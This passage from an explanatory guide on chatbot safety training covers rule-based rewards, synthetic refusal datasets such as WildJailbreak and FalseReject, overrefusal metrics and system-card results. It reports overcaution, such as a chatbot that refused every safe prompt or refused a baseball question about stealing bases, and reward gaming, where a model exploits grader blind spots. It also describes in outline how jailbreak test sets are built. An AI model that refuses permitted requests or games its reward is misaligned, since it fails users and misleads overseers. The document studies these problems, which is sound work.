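3. The grader, the moderation model and other automatic filters check the candidate. If the program asked for a judgemental refusal and got a polite one, it discards the answer and samples another.
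4. The rules rank the four finished answers. All four go into the comparison set, and the perfect refusal also becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning.

Developers can reuse much of the policy's wording to request synthetic answers. For example, a developer who has written "the answer criticises the user" for the grader can use the same description to request an answer that does so.

This procedure also lets the developer control the mixture of answers, for example by including a needless refusal for every safe prompt. Mu and colleagues had also asked their human annotators for four varied answers per prompt, but had to keep explaining what "diverse" meant and supplying examples. That process led to the shortage of low-rated refusals that spoiled their first human-trained reward model.

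The third step is the weak point, because the grader helps select the data that the researchers later use to test the reward. If the grader fails to recognise a certain kind of moralising sentence as judgemental, refusals containing such sentences can pass as perfect. The chatbot then learns to imitate them during supervised fine-tuning, the fitted weights favour them, and the held-out comparisons contain the same mistake, so the reward's error rate could stay close to zero. The moderation model and the other filters may catch some of these cases, but the gold set is the only one of the three datasets in which a person has checked the grader's judgement.

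### Why the ideal answers become demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes. Before reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues' medium-sized helpful-only model refused in the ideal style on 0.0% of the prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the synthetic refusals added to its supervised fine-tuning data, it did so on 56.2%, which gave reinforcement learning good refusals to reinforce. OpenAI had added synthetic demonstrations to GPT-4's training for the same purpose.

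A pipeline can also lose demonstrations without anyone noticing. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They instructed the model to refuse each of about 40,000 harmful prompts and used a classifier to check that it had. With one attempt per prompt, the model gave no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.9%). A simple pipeline would drop these prompts, which may well be the ones on which the model most needs training.

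Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left 79 prompts (0.2%) without a refusal. Another remedy was to attach a stock refusal to each failed prompt, which takes less computation but gives the model a reply unrelated to the request. López-Ávila and colleagues did not claim that any of the remedies produced the best final model. Their count shows why resampling matters in a procedure like Mu and colleagues', because the prompts that fail a filter are unlikely to be a random selection.

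The model that writes the demonstrations may also matter. When another model's answers to safe prompts were replaced with verified answers from Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, its overrefusal after training fell from 15.2% to 5.2% on XSTest, a hand-written set of safe prompts with alarming words. The replacement answers had passed a check that the originals had not, which may explain part of the drop.

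### Writing requests that only look unsafe

Boundary prompts are hard to collect in bulk because most real requests are either clearly harmless or clearly harmful. For GPT-4, OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite unsafe prompts into boundary prompts, keeping each one as similar as possible to the original.

In an invented example, "Write a text message that will trick my grandmother into giving away her bank password" could become "Write a text message that will warn my grandmother about people who trick you into giving away your bank password". The two prompts share most of their words, including "trick" and "password", so a model trained to refuse the first and answer the second cannot rely on those words to tell them apart.

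López-Ávila and colleagues use a generator to write two new prompts from each harmful one, a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless request on the same topic that it should answer. Adding the harmless requests to training cut refusals of similar unseen requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

The best-known open collection is WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 prompts and answers. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built it from four kinds of prompt:

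- **Plain harmful (50,050).** GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals.
- **Plain benign (50,050).** GPT-4 wrote safe requests that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, following the categories of XSTest. One asks how to "eliminate the risk of bacteria" in raw sushi. GPT-3.5 answered them.
- **Disguised harmful (82,728).** Language models rewrote the plain harmful requests using two to seven jailbreak tactics (ways of talking a chatbot out of its rules) taken from real conversations. Filters removed versions that had drifted off topic or become harmless. Each kept the refusal written for the plain version.
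- **Disguised benign (78,706).** These have the same elaborate role-play and fake instructions wrapped around a safe request.

Without the last group, a model can learn to treat any strange, wordy prompt as an attack. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained only on the harmful kinds refused 54% of disguised safe requests. *Olmo 3* (2025) still includes results on the collection's harmful and benign test prompts.

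A generator that writes each safe prompt in one pass tends to produce easy ones. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead has several models work against each other. One model first extracts people, places, objects and ideas from known toxic prompts to give the generator varied material. The generator then writes a request that sounds dangerous but is harmless, and another model, the discriminator, judges whether it is really unsafe. The request next goes to a pool of chatbots, at least one of which must refuse it. A final model checks that the request is harmless. If the request fails any of these tests, the generator gets the feedback and tries again.

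FalseReject contains about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. Chatbots refused its prompts 40% of the time on average, compared with 12% for XSTest, so the method does find harder cases. But the method requires a refusal, and chatbots also refuse requests that really are harmful, so any harmful request that the judging models mistake for a safe one is especially likely to get through. Zhang and colleagues had people check the test prompts, but only the models checked the training prompts.

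Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a similar loop to make a much smaller set of 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 that only look harmful. A safety classifier had to flag each harmless prompt before a judging model decided whether the flag was a mistake. Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote the prompts, judged them and wrote the answers, so its errors could carry through every stage.

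The harmful half of the prompts came from an existing collection. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, identified which safety-related ideas each prompt activated. A program then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new ideas per word. A 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a repetitive 212-word request about the justification of violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

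### What a generator cannot supply

Neither the reward nor the prompt generator can determine the content policy. For example, someone has to draw the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information before a generator can write prompts on either side of it. López-Ávila and colleagues call this line a "normative deployment choice".

A ready-made dataset reflects its makers' choices about which requests are harmful and how to answer them. In one of WildJailbreak's sample harmful prompts, the user asks the chatbot to diagnose their symptoms and say whether they have a psychotic disorder. Mu and colleagues' sample policy has no medical category, and a company that makes software for psychiatrists might want the chatbot to answer. WildJailbreak's makers also asked for detailed refusals, which would lose points under a policy that calls for one or two sentences. FalseReject's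 training answers explain the safe reading of a request, then warn about the unsafe one and close with a reminder to be careful. A developer who wanted plain compliance would have to rewrite them.

Large general-purpose datasets can contain answers that almost no safety policy would approve. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that Dolci, an open dataset for fine-tuning, included several examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Developers who add public data to their own therefore need to filter it the same way.

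The other gap is in the kinds of case a generator produces. Li and colleagues trained models from two families on WildJailbreak and on their own set, and measured how often each refused safe prompts:

| Training data | XSTest, Llama 3.1 | XSTest, Qwen3.5 | FalseReject, Llama 3.1 | FalseReject, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) | 6.4% | 6.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Li and colleagues' set (2,400 examples) | 34.8% | 18.8% | 10.5% | 8.9% |

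WildJailbreak's plain safe prompts are modelled on XSTest, and Li and colleagues' loop is modelled on FalseReject. Models trained on each set do well on the benchmark it was modelled on. Each set mainly taught models to handle the kind of boundary case that its generator writes. The difference in size does not explain this, since a random 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak gave much the same pattern. The sets also differ in their harmful prompts and the style of their answers, which may explain part of the pattern. Still, a developer who trained on WildJailbreak and tested only on XSTest would have thought overrefusal was nearly solved.

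More samples from the same generator are unlikely to close such a gap, so developers also need material from outside it. WildJailbreak's disguises came from tactics real users had tried. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people try to get around the model's restrictions and trained on their rankings of its answers. This made the model more robust, though people continued to find ways past its restrictions.

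## How are unsafe answers and overrefusal measured?

The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels, which refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, also got a perfect score for safety. A safety score therefore means little without a second score for needless refusals. Mu and colleagues defined the pair like this:

- **Not-Unsafe** is the share of all answers that contain no disallowed content.
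- **Not-Overrefuse** is the share of answers to safe prompts that are not refusals.

Neither score measures the quality of an answer. In one of the paper's examples of an illogical reply, the chatbot changes the subject and asks whether the user likes pizza. A chatbot that replied to everything this way would get 100% on both scores, because the reply is neither unsafe nor a refusal. Mu and colleagues also measured how often the chatbot refused in the ideal style and tested its general capabilities, and a chatbot that only asked about pizza would fail both.

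### The F1 score

To compare chatbots with one number, Mu and colleagues combined the two scores into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is Not-Unsafe and *b* is Not-Overrefuse. The name F1 comes from work on classifiers, where the score combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) with recall (the share of items deserving a flag that were flagged). The inputs here are different, so these figures are not comparable with classifiers' F1 scores.

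After the team corrected the human labels, the retrained chatbot scored 100% on Not-Unsafe and 84.7% on Not-Overrefuse when people judged its answers. Its F1 score is 2 × 1.00 × 0.847 / 1.847, or 91.7%. An ordinary average would be 92.4%, so the choice of mean hardly matters when both scores are high. But a chatbot that refuses everything gets an F1 score of zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 50%.

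The formula weights the two scores equally, so a percentage point of needless refusals counts about as much against a chatbot as a point of unsafe answers. In the same evaluation, the helpful-only chatbot, which had no safety training, scored 93.6% on Not-Unsafe and 98.1% on Not-Overrefuse. Its F1 score of 95.8% was higher than that of a chatbot that gave no unsafe answers.

Many people would reject that ranking, and a small change to the formula reverses it. A weighted harmonic mean lets the developer decide how much each score counts:

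$$F_w=\frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{a}+\dfrac{1-w}{b}}$$

With *w* = 0.5 this is the ordinary F1 score. The two chatbots tie when *w* is about 0.70, which gives unsafe answers about 2.4 times the weight of needless refusals. Above that, the cautious chatbot trained on human labels scores higher.

A single weight also wouldn't suit every topic. Mu and colleagues' content policy covers both erotic content and criminal advice, and a mildly erotic paragraph lowers the score as much as working malware does.

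### How the mix of prompts changes the score

Because Not-Unsafe covers all answers, including those to safe prompts, a developer can raise it by adding safe prompts to the test, without changing the chatbot.

In Mu and colleagues' human evaluation, only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. The helpful-only chatbot's Not-Unsafe score of 93.6% corresponds to about 22 unsafe answers, probably all in reply to those 70 prompts. If so, the chatbot gave unsafe content in response to nearly a third of the requests it should have refused. Counting only those requests would lower its Not-Unsafe score to about 68% and its F1 score to about 80%. The chatbot trained on human labels would keep its F1 score of 91.7%, well above the helpful-only chatbot's.

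The ranking of the two chatbots therefore depends on the denominator as well as the weights. Other tests of the same helpful-only chatbot fit this explanation. It scored 87% on an internal set in which 56% of the prompts called for a refusal, and it scored 69% on 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe.

Reporting the unsafe rate separately for requests the model should refuse avoids the problem and shows how few cases the result is based on. With 70 such requests, each unsafe answer changes the rate by 1.4 percentage points.

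Training also adds noise, since a model's behaviour can shift from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next. Mu and colleagues evaluated five saved versions from near the end of each run and reported the average.

### Tests made of safe prompts

XSTest, the hand-written set of safe prompts with alarming words, is a common test of overrefusal. Mu and colleagues dropped 52 of its 250 safe prompts because they fell outside the content policy, and tested their chatbots on the other 198.

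These prompts were easy. The helpful-only chatbot refused at most one, and the chatbot trained on human labels refused nine, or 4.5%. But the chatbot trained on human labels refused 15.6% of the safe prompts in the team's internal set, which included requests near the boundaries of the policy.

The human evaluation suggests an even wider gap. At least 85 of its 283 safe prompts must have come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, because XSTest supplied only 198. The chatbot trained on human labels refused about 43 of the 283. If about nine of those refusals were again on XSTest prompts, the other 34 were on WildChat prompts, a refusal rate of roughly 40%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that a chatbot can learn that "kill a Python process" is harmless and still refuse real requests that discuss sensitive subjects.

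The WildChat prompts had also passed through a filter based on the moderation model, but researchers who read them decided that many should be answered. A test that takes its "unsafe" prompts straight from a classifier may therefore include requests that a chatbot should not refuse. It will then count some good answers as suspicious and some needless refusals as safe.

FalseReject's test set is harder because it includes only prompts that at least one chatbot from a pool refused. This makes it useful for finding faults, but the refusal rate on it doesn't estimate how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users. The prompts also reflect the weaknesses of those chatbots, and a later model may have different weaknesses.

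The set averages only 25 prompts per category, so the scores for single categories are much less precise than the overall score. For example, if a chatbot refuses five of the 25 prompts in a category, its true refusal rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%.

A test made only of safe prompts has the opposite flaw to one made only of harmful prompts, because a chatbot that complies with every request will get full marks. The helpful-only chatbot, for example, got a near-perfect score on XSTest. Developers need to run both kinds of test on the same version of the model, with the same settings.

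### Who decides whether an answer is unsafe?

Testing a chatbot can require thousands of judgements, so developers usually leave most of them to software. Mu and colleagues used three automatic judges on the flagged WildChat prompts, with five answers to each prompt:

- **A moderation model.** This is the classifier that the team had also used to select the prompts.
- **Llama Guard 2.** Meta trained this language model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.
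- **A prompted language model.** The team reused the grader from its rule-based reward, with instructions that describe the content policy. For the evaluation, they turned each probability into a yes or no, using a cut-off that they had tuned on the gold set.

The judges often rated the same answers differently. The prompted grader classified 30.7% of the helpful-only chatbot's answers as unsafe, compared with 26.3% for the moderation model and 14.3% for Llama Guard 2.

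Llama Guard 2 classed 1.2% of answers from the chatbot trained on human labels as unsafe, compared with 1.0% for the moderation model and 0.2% for the prompted grader. Its other results look more lenient than the other judges' results, so no single correction would convert one judge's scores into another's.

The judges probably disagree mainly because they apply different definitions of unsafe content, although mistakes must account for some of the difference. The prompted grader had instructions based on Mu and colleagues' own policy, and Llama Guard 2 did not.

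The choice of judge also changes the apparent benefit of safety training. Compared with the helpful-only chatbot, the one trained on human labels gave more than a hundred times fewer unsafe answers when measured with the prompted grader, but only about twelve times fewer when measured with Llama Guard 2. All three judges ranked the chatbots in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

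Refusals are easier to recognise. On XSTest, the team compared its grader with GPT-4, using the benchmark's classification instructions. The two results never differed by more than half a percentage point, or one prompt.

Using the training grader as the judge can also hide failures. If the grader doesn't recognise some kind of disallowed content, the model may learn to produce more of it during reinforcement learning, and the evaluation will miss it too. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that the errors could be correlated. Their test prompts did not overlap with the training prompts, and the evaluation used none of the fitted weights, but these precautions don't correct errors in the grader itself.

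The other judges and the human evaluation give better protection. In the human evaluation, researchers from the team saw answers from three chatbots in random order, without the models' names. They decided which response type each prompt called for and which type each answer was. They knew the policy very well, which probably made their judgements consistent, but because they all came from the team, the test measured agreement with one group's reading of the policy.

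### Harder tests for newer models

OpenAI used to publish results for both unsafe answers and overrefusal on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. An automatic grader checked the answers, according to the company's *evaluations hub*. Newer models did so well on the standard set that the results no longer showed much progress, so OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks. These are difficult conversations based on real use, chosen around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally.

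The table gives the percentage of answers without disallowed content from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a flagship model called Sol and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 94.0% | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
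| Hate | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 94.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

These scores cover only unsafe output. They come from the models alone, without the filters and monitors that OpenAI adds in its products. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also says readers should generally not compare them with scores in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and prompts change.

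Some categories seem to be small. Every gore score OpenAI reports, including those for older models, is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65 conversations. If so, Sol gave six more disallowed answers than GPT-5.5, a difference that could be chance. Luna gave 14 more, which is less likely to be chance.

OpenAI also simulated Sol's release to estimate what happens in ordinary use. It took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data, had Sol rewrite the last answer, and labelled the new answers automatically. From this, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate the harassment policy.

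The simulation and the benchmark can show changes in opposite directions. Sol gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's sexual content (5.2% versus 5.6%), but in the simulation, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. The evidence for that rise is not strong, since OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for testing several categories. Still, a model can improve on the hard cases that testers collected while making more mistakes in the much larger number of ordinary conversations.

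At such low rates, even a very accurate judge can distort the measured rate. If it wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000, it adds 10 false violations per 100,000 answers, which is more than the harassment forecast. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It compares simulations of the new and old models, which should cancel some of the errors they share.

### Both error rates in the GPT-6 results

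OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it gains on one measure without losing on the other. The company counts excessive or judgemental caveats as faults, along with outright refusals. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the requests came from real use and from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

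A chart like this is more informative than an F1 score because the reader can decide how much each error matters. When one model is better on both axes, as Astra was here, it is better under any weighting of the two errors.

In biology, the improvement in safety had a cost. OpenAI tested the models on severe requests, on dual-use ones (which could serve research or a weapon) and on benign ones. The first two rows give the share of safe responses, and the last gives the share of benign requests that the model did not needlessly refuse:

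| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, safe | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use, safe | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Benign, not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. An F1 score based on the results for severe and benign requests would rise from 96.5% to 98.8%, hiding the increase in needless refusals. Most people would probably accept this tradeoff for biological weapons, though a biologist who uses the model all day might notice the extra refusals.

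SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found a similar trade-off with a test called BioTIER. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's table, which covers the models without the full safeguards. BioTIER also counts refusals, which include replies that don't give a substantive answer, so a safe but partly helpful reply to a dangerous request can count as a failure.

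Jailbreak test results are especially easy to misread on their own. In one set of cyber attacks, the small GPT-6 Luna resisted 87.5%, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI noted that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, even legitimate ones.

The way OpenAI chose these attacks also exaggerates progress. Attacking models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol predictably resisted only 5.8% of the attacks in the high-risk biology set, while Astra resisted 97.3%. Half of the attacks came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra had not simply memorised the answers. But a fair comparison of old and new models would need attacks aimed equally at both.

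Testing the whole product can hide a fault in the model. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help evading biological screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version rarely refused them when OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers. All the versions with production safeguards refused, so a test of the full product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. However, a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests does not show how the updated version responds to safe ones.

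### Requests with more than one right answer

All these tests depend on being able to label each request as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a request that doesn't fit either label. A user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and could be planning a holiday show, a school project or a bomb. A full answer might be harmful, but a flat refusal would fail most of the people who ask.

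For such requests, the useful test is whether the output itself stays within the policy. OpenAI now calls its main measure the safe completion rate, and for Astra it covers the model's actions as well as its words. A refusal still counts as a safe completion, so helpfulness needs a separate measure.

The right response can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky, and it gives vetted security organisations more freedom through its Daybreak Blue programme. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under its usual restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI intended both results, but a test set with one correct response type per prompt would count one of them as a failure.

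## Did rule-based rewards beat human safety labels?

Rule-based rewards did better than human safety labels on needless refusals, but not on safety. In Mu and colleagues' main comparison, the chatbot trained with rules refused far fewer safe requests than the one trained on human labels and had a higher F1 score. It also gave more unsafe answers, and much of its F1 lead comes from how the paper counts those answers.

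### Three chatbots

Mu and colleagues used PPO to train three chatbots of about GPT-4's size. All three learned from the same general helpfulness data, and the helpful-only chatbot learned from nothing else. The second also learned from human safety labels, and the third from the machine-written ideal answers and the rule-based reward.

The human labels were a strong baseline because the annotators knew both policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each safety prompt, an annotator drew four answers from a helpful-only model and rated each from 1 to 7, aiming for a wide spread of ratings. Annotators could instruct the model to produce a particular kind of answer, such as a perfect refusal. They also supplied an ideal answer, copying one of the four or writing their own, and these became demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

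Four ratings for each of the 5,871 training prompts come to about 23,500 in total, roughly 45 times as many as the 518 answers the researchers labelled for the rules.

The two safety-trained chatbots were trained on the same safety prompts, but some prompts were labelled differently for each. The human labels divided the training prompts equally between hard refusals and safe requests (2,679 each). The automatic labels used for the rules put 2,537 prompts under hard refusals and 2,855 under safe requests, which may have tilted the rule-trained chatbot slightly towards answering.

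### The chatbot that refused everything

The published comparison used the second attempt at a chatbot trained on human labels. The first attempt refused every safe prompt because its comparison data contained too few low-rated refusals.

Examples of bad refusals were scarce because only about 890 of the 2,679 safe prompts came with one. Each of the 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal could supply an example of a good refusal, so good examples could outnumber bad ones by about three to one.

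Suppose a reward model scored answers only on whether they were refusals. If refusals won three out of four comparisons, each refusal would score about 1.1 points higher than a non-refusal, the difference that corresponds to three-to-one odds. A language model trained with PPO could then get the higher score on every prompt by always refusing. The real reward model was not quite that crude, but refusing was probably still the more reliable way to earn a high score, because a refusal is much easier to write than a good answer.

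Adding a stock refusal to every safe prompt brought the ratio to about one to one, but the retrained chatbot still refused about 15% of safe requests. The reward model had only about 50 stock refusals to learn from, so it may have learned to penalize those particular wordings more than refusals in general.

It is hard to say how much this episode should count against human labels. The mistake came from the instructions, and a team that has read about the problem can avoid it. But Mu and colleagues made the mistake despite having experienced annotators and detailed guidelines.

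### The main results

For the blind human evaluation, Mu and colleagues reported 283 safe prompts and 70 that called for a hard refusal. However, the published percentages fit slightly smaller totals, 268 safe prompts and 330 in all. The counts in the last two columns follow from those totals:

| Chatbot | Not-Unsafe | Not-Overrefuse | F1 | Unsafe answers (of 330) | Needless refusals (of 268) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
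| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 21 | 5 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 0 | 41 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 9 | 8 |

The chatbot trained on human labels gave nine fewer unsafe answers than the one trained with rules, but it needlessly refused 33 more requests. Some of its refusals were absurd. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The chatbot trained on human labels refused, presumably because of the word "stealing", while the other two chatbots answered.

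The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 5.4 F1 points higher than the one trained on human safety labels, a gap too large to be chance. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only chatbot, which could easily be chance given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

On XSTest, the rule-trained chatbot refused one of the 198 safe prompts, compared with nine for the chatbot trained on human labels. By the same rough estimate as before, it refused about one in ten safe WildChat prompts, compared with about four in ten for the other chatbot.

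The results for safety go the other way. These are the shares of unsafe answers to the 790 WildChat prompts that the moderation model had flagged:

| Chatbot | Prompted grader | Moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 30.7% | 26.3% | 14.3% |
| Human labels | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Rules | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe answers, but human labels removed nearly all of them. In 1,000 answers to prompts like these, the rule-trained chatbot would give between 40 and 48 unsafe ones, and the chatbot trained on human labels between 2 and 12. Mu and colleagues and OpenAI's announcement both called the safety of the two approaches "comparable", which understates the difference, because the rule-trained chatbot would give more than three times as many unsafe answers.

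Training on human labels also produced better refusal style, which is surprising because the rules specify that style in such detail. Among the medium-sized models, the chatbot trained on human labels refused in the ideal style on 93.8% of the prompts that called for a hard refusal, compared with 76.7% for the one trained on rules.

### How the count of unsafe answers affects the F1 score

The test includes safe prompts, which reduce the effect of unsafe answers on the F1 score. This is why the helpful-only chatbot has a higher F1 score than the one trained on human labels, and it also helps the rule-trained chatbot.

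OpenAI's announcement described the safety measure differently, as the percentage of unsafe prompts the model correctly refuses. The human-evaluation figures can't be that percentage, because no whole number out of 70 gives 93.6%.

An F1 score that counted unsafe answers only among requests that deserved a refusal would be closer to OpenAI's description. If all nine of the rule-trained chatbot's unsafe answers were replies to the 62 such requests, about 14.5% of those replies were unsafe. Its Not-Unsafe score on them would be 85.5%, and its F1 score would fall below that of human labels. The table repeats the calculation for the team's internal test set, where 750 of the 1,338 prompts called for a hard or soft refusal:

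| Chatbot | Human evaluation, published F1 | Human evaluation, recalculated | Internal set, published F1 | Internal set, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 95.8% | 79.0% | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Human labels | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Rules | 97.1% | 90.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% |

The recalculated figures are rough, since a few of the unsafe answers may have been replies to safe requests. On these figures, the two safety-trained chatbots are about level, with each slightly ahead on one test. The helpful-only chatbot drops to last on both, as expected for a model without safety training.

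The figures of 97.1 and 91.7 are weak evidence that rules are better overall. The underlying counts are more useful because they show how the two chatbots' trade-offs differ. A company running a homework helper might prefer the rule-trained one, while a company worried about bomb-making instructions might prefer the other.

A fairer test would compare the methods at the same level of safety. One of the runs with hand-set weights comes close for medium-sized models. With the class values multiplied by ten, the rule-trained chatbot scored 98.6% on Not-Unsafe and refused 12.3% of safe prompts, while the chatbot trained on human labels scored 99.3% and refused 24.7%. This is probably the paper's best evidence that rules can improve the trade-off between safety and refusals of safe prompts, rather than just make the chatbot more permissive. However, it comes from a single configuration, and the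 prompted grader that supplied the training signal also did the scoring.

### What the rules add to other reward models

In the main comparison, the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards differed from the one trained on human labels in both its reward and the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning.

The demonstrations probably don't explain much of the gap. Before reinforcement learning, the medium-sized models trained on human-written and machine-written demonstrations had nearly identical F1 scores, 89.8% and 89.9%. Afterward, their scores were 85.7% and 94.1%. Reinforcement learning against the human-trained reward model made the model that started from human demonstrations safer but much more likely to refuse.

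Mu and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they kept the demonstrations and prompts the same and added the rules to a reward model that already favoured refusals. One experiment used the repaired reward model trained on human labels, and the other used a reward model trained on safety labels collected under an outdated policy.

The second case is common in practice. Weng told VentureBeat that OpenAI discusses the details of a policy for so long that the policy may have changed by the end.

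These are the results for medium-sized models. The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for the two error measures in most rows, so the figures here follow the directions that Mu and colleagues describe in the text:

| Reward model | Not-Unsafe, without rules | Not-Unsafe, with rules | Not-Overrefuse, without rules | Not-Overrefuse, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 93.7% |
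| Human labels | 99.3% | 96.2% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| Outdated labels | 96.8% | 97.9% | 80.1% | 90.8% |

Adding the rules to the human-trained reward model cut needless refusals from 24.7% to 8.3% but raised unsafe answers from 0.7% to 3.8%. Mu and colleagues presented these runs as evidence that the rules improve safety for reward models with different tendencies, but here the rules reduced safety while improving the balance between the two errors.

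The run with outdated labels is stronger evidence for the rules. Needless refusals fell by more than half, while safety rose by about a point, which could be chance. The share of hard refusals in the ideal style rose from 0% to 75.2%. The old labels had taught the chatbot to refuse in a style that didn't fit the new policy, and the rules corrected this without anyone relabelling the old data.

With rules, all three chatbots had F1 scores of about 94%, compared with 85.7% to 89.9% without them. The two original reward models that favoured refusals still produced safer chatbots that refused more often, so a developer who wants extra caution might benefit from combining human labels with rules.

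The first row of the table is a less clean comparison than the other two. The helpful-only chatbot without rules also lacked the synthetic demonstrations and the safety prompts, so the improvement in that row can't be attributed to the rules alone.

### What 518 human labels can do

Mu and colleagues also tested whether human labels would work as well if they used only as many as the rules needed. They cut the human safety data to 518 answers, spread evenly over the types of behaviour and content categories, and trained another medium-sized chatbot. They still used the full set of safety prompts during reinforcement learning.

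The chatbot refused 28.5% of safe prompts, compared with 6.3% for the rule-trained one and 24.7% for the one trained on all the human labels. It almost never refused in the ideal style (1.2%). Its Not-Unsafe score was 94.9%, about the same as with rules and lower than with all the human labels.

The paper describes this run as slightly worse than both of the others on both measures. That is accurate for the comparison with the full human data but not for the comparison with the rules, where this run was practically equal on safety and more than slightly worse on needless refusals. Mu and colleagues suspected that so little data could not teach the reward model to distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer.

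The researchers called the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people had labelled the two datasets. A bigger difference is that a rating from 1 to 7 gives one number per answer, while for the rules the researchers marked more than a dozen propositions per answer. They used these marks to correct a grader that then judged every answer in training. The rules also benefited from some 27,000 machine-written answers.

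The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred ratings are not enough to train an ordinary reward model. It doesn't show that the rules made the difference, because Mu and colleagues did not supplement the small human dataset with synthetic data. A developer could do so by, for example, training a language model to imitate the 518 ratings and having it label thousands more answers.

### How far to trust the judges

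The automatic evaluation reuses the propositions from training, which could favour the rule-trained chatbot. Besides the precautions described earlier, Mu and colleagues mainly replied that the grader is accurate on the gold set and that they had also used other judges. The first reply is only partly convincing, because the answers in the gold set came from a prompted model. The grader may make errors on answers that reinforcement learning has shaped to score well with it that it does not make on the gold set.

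The other judges' results are more reassuring. If the rule-trained chatbot had learned to exploit the grader's blind spots, the grader would flag unusually few of its answers compared with other judges. On the WildChat prompts, the grader flagged 4.0% of them, only slightly below Llama Guard 2's 4.8%. The relative gap was much larger for the chatbot trained on human labels (0.2% against 1.2%), which had never trained against the grader. These results show little sign that the rule-trained chatbot exploited the grader, although all three judges could share a blind spot.

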